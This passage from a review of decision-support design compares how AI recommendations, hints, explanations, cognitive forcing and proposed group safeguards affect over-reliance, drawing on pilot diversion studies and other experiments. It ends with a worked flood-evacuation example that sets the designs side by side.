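| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The remaining three pilots preferred Berlin for other reasons. Pilots with recommendations were significantly more likely than pilots without AI to choose Hanover and overlook the traffic (P = .02 on a one-sided test). Knowing the tool's limits evidently did not prevent this. The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and considered the problem themselves.

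The evidence for adding hints to the recommendations is weaker. If the hints had no effect, the combined version would still do at least this much better in about 16 percent of experiments of this size. Pilots with no AI made the fewest mistakes of this kind, so the results are better evidence for a clear table of facts than for either AI design.

The hints also influenced pilots more than their designers intended. Pilots without AI dismissed Berlin's slightly wet runway as unimportant or did not mention it. The versions with AI marked it in red, and several pilots found this hard to ignore even though they knew the runway was safe. One said the colour had made him look at Hanover. Designers therefore do some of the interpreting when they choose what to mark in red, even if the screen recommends nothing.

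Recommendations did not save time compared with hints. After an engine failure in the first scenario, pilots with recommendations decided an average of 85 seconds faster than pilots without AI, compared with 99 seconds faster for those with hints and 119 seconds faster for those with both. The groups were small, and the three AI versions did not differ significantly from one another.

In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic. Pilots with hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although this evidence is weaker (P = .07). Zhang and colleagues think the hints let pilots plan for an urgent landing in Casablanca, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. The advantage disappeared when Hamburg closed, because the pilots had prepared for an urgent landing and now had plenty of time to choose an airport.

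All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca in the heart attack scenario, including seven of the eight who had no AI, so most pilots would have gone there anyway. If the researchers had tested only the version with recommendations, they might have attributed this choice to the tool, especially since four pilots they consulted beforehand had said they would avoid Casablanca.

When their preferred airport was not on the tool's list, some pilots relaxed a criterion they thought unimportant and watched the ranking change. This could reveal why the tool's recommendations differed from their choice, and one pilot thought further when he could not get the tool to recommend his airport. But the pilots who succeeded took the result as confirmation, even though it is poor evidence if they had adjusted the criteria until they got the answer they wanted.

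### Why explanations often fail

A common remedy for over-reliance is to explain why an AI made its recommendation, so that people can recognise a bad reason and reject the advice. But they may not read the explanation carefully, or may not know enough to judge it.

In Zhang's study, 200 people read short biographies and guessed each person's profession with help from an AI. Some also saw which words had influenced the AI's guess. These explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the biographies were easy, but helped less as they became harder, and tended to increase over-reliance on the hardest ones.

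This makes sense because a reader who already suspects that someone is a surgeon can tell when the AI has relied on the wrong word, while a reader with no idea can see which words the AI relied on but not whether it should have. Crisis decisions are usually more like the hard biographies than the easy ones.

In a second experiment, 34 people identified images while researchers recorded their brain activity to estimate mental effort. Participants used the AI's advice less appropriately on difficult images, and explanations made no significant difference. Both tasks were artificial and the participants were not experts, but the nurses described earlier also followed misleading predictions when a display highlighted the vital signs behind those predictions.

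Over-reliance can also grow with familiarity. Zhang gave 47 people 50 biographies and found that they followed the AI's wrong guesses more often as they went on. Spreading the work over ten short sessions, with breaks of at least an hour, did not prevent this. A design that works well in a 90-minute experiment may therefore work less well for someone who uses it every day.

Vasconcelos and colleagues, whom Zhang cites, found that explanations can help if they make the advice easier to check. If software reports that a bridge is closed, a dispatcher can check this within seconds from a live picture of the bridge, but not from a chart of how much weight the model gave to each sensor.

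People may also want a different kind of explanation than designers provide. Only three of the 32 pilots who used the diversion tool asked why it recommended a particular airport. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what its figures covered, such as whether the fuel estimate included the final reserve. Knowing what the figures covered might have led more pilots to notice that the tool left out traffic.

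### Making people think before they see advice

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs meant to make people think harder about an AI's suggestions. Participants made decisions about the nutritional content of meals. In one version, they had to give their own answer before they could see the AI's. In another, they had to wait before the AI's answer appeared. These designs, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people disliked them.

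Pilots already do something similar with each other. A captain in the diversion experiment said he avoids naming his preferred airport first, because the first officer may just agree. If the first officer speaks first, the captain gets a second opinion and may learn of his mistakes. A system that waits for the pilot's answer would preserve this advantage.

People who commit to an answer before seeing a recommendation may reject good advice as well as bad. Mastrianni and colleagues cite several experiments in which forcing people to answer first made them accept fewer recommendations, correct or not. In their own study, participants often answered before the recommendation appeared. In 51 decisions, they kept a wrong initial answer after a correct recommendation appeared.

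Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not reliably protect a right answer either. The physicians who used CORA had all answered alone first, yet they often gave up a right answer when CORA contradicted it. The order may also matter less for experts than the early experiments suggested, since physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues improved whether the AI's opinion came first or second.

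Time pressure makes it harder to choose when to show people an AI's advice. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants saw an AI's prediction at the start and moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, participants answered before seeing the AI's advice and were more willing to change their answers when they had more time. In both experiments, people who were short of time seem to have stayed close to the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own.

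In a third experiment, by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the AI's advice first, and about as accurately as when they saw it later. None of these participants were experts in their tasks, but the results suggest that making people answer before they see the advice is a poor use of time when they have only a minute to act.

A Patriot crew could not have spared that minute, but planners choosing fixed targets often can. The pause is more useful if the officer has to look at something new, such as a recent satellite picture, before writing down what the building is. Otherwise the officer may copy the label from the target file and then agree with it.

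### Proposals for groups

Most of these experiments tested one person with one screen, or did not measure the effect on a team. Comes has proposed a research agenda of three aims for systems that many people and many AI programs use together, but she reports no test of these aims.

Her first aim is to let people keep revising their interpretation of events. One way is to design a fallback from high levels of automation, in which the system would slow down, show where its information came from, invite disagreement and, if necessary, hand the decision to people. But a sudden handover could make matters worse, as on Air France 447, so people would need a warning and some explanation of the problem before the system stopped helping.

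Comes's second aim is collective control over the whole network. If one program predicts a flood, another may close roads and a third may redirect ambulances because of the closures. A "circuit breaker" could stop the chain until someone had checked the first prediction. She also wants systems to show how uncertain a decision is and how far its effects may spread, and to let people trace how earlier decisions affected the information they now receive. A circuit breaker delays the response whenever it stops a correct chain, so designers would have to measure false stops as well as the errors it prevented.

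The third aim is to leave room for values to change. A system that plans evacuations might be built on the assumption that saving ten minutes is worth separating a family. Comes wants people to be able to see and revise such assumptions, and to disagree when they find a trade-off morally unacceptable. This could help an agency like the one whose treatment centres frightened families. But a debate about values can last for days, so agencies would have to hold most of it before the emergency.

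A separate proposal from 2026 would make the premises of a decision explicit and open to challenge. At Mann Gulch, one premise was that the crew faced a 10:00 fire. At Minab, it was that the building still belonged to the naval base. If officers had seen that premise beside the date it was last checked, they might have asked for a new picture.

The list can include only premises that someone or some program has recognised. The designers of a real diversion tool might not think to list normal traffic at Hanover as a premise, for the same reason that they left traffic out of the calculation. Officers might also accept a long list as a formality, without checking each premise. The proposal needs a test in which some premises are false and others are missing from the list.

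Logs of who relied on which information could record what the system displayed, what people opened, and whether they changed their minds. They would mainly help people review decisions afterwards. Such logs might have recorded what Maven displayed about the school, or what answers ChatGPT gave the Finnish medical students.

A log cannot show everything that matters about how people rely on automation. Investigators of the Air France crash could work out when the flight director's crossbars appeared, but not whether the pilot was following them. Requiring people to log their reasons interrupts them, and they may write whatever will look best later. The effect of logging on judgement during a crisis is untested.

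### One flood evacuation on different screens

Suppose it is 8 p.m. and a river is 90 centimetres below the top of a levee, rising 20 centimetres an hour. The water should reach the top at about 12:30 a.m. Moving the residents of a nearby nursing home would take three hours, so the emergency manager has to start by 9:30. A fire crew then reports by radio that water is seeping through the foot of the levee, so the levee could fail long before the river reaches the top. The decision-support software has the river level but not the radio report.

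| Design | What the manager would see | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation display | "Start the evacuation at 9 p.m." | Yes |
| Status display | Water reaches the top in 4.5 hours; evacuation takes 3 hours | Yes, with pilots and trauma clinicians |
| Critiquing | After the manager enters a 9:15 start: "This leaves 15 minutes to spare" | Yes, in a blood laboratory |
| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against "the levee will hold until the water reaches the top" and "it may fail earlier" | Indirect evidence only |
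| Continuous hints | The nursing home has been marked yellow since 7:30, when the spare time fell to two hours | Yes, with pilots |
| Cognitive forcing | A box for the manager's own start time and reason, followed by the recommendation | Yes, mostly with non-experts |
| Flexible interpretation | "Forecasts now disagree", with their sources and a request for other agencies' views | No |
| Collective control | "Bus orders paused until someone confirms the flood forecast" | No |
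| Room for values to change | "This plan puts speed ahead of keeping couples together", with an option to change the priority | No |
| Explicit premises | "Assumes the levee is sound; last inspected in March", with a button to dispute it | No |
| Reliance log | A record that the manager opened the forecast at 8:02 and the recommendation at 8:03 | No |

The status display could mislead the manager even if it were accurate, because the time until the water reaches the top hardly matters if the levee is about to break. The manager would have to connect the radio report with the figures. A stated premise that the levee is sound would make the contradiction easier to see. The cognitive forcing box might do the same, if the manager had typed "9 p.m., because the river won't reach the top before midnight".

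Filling in that box might take a minute, which is fine with 90 minutes to spare. But after the report of seepage, nobody knows how much time is left. The manager could send for the buses immediately and ask an engineer to inspect the levee while the buses are on the way, since turning back an empty bus is easier than making up a late start.
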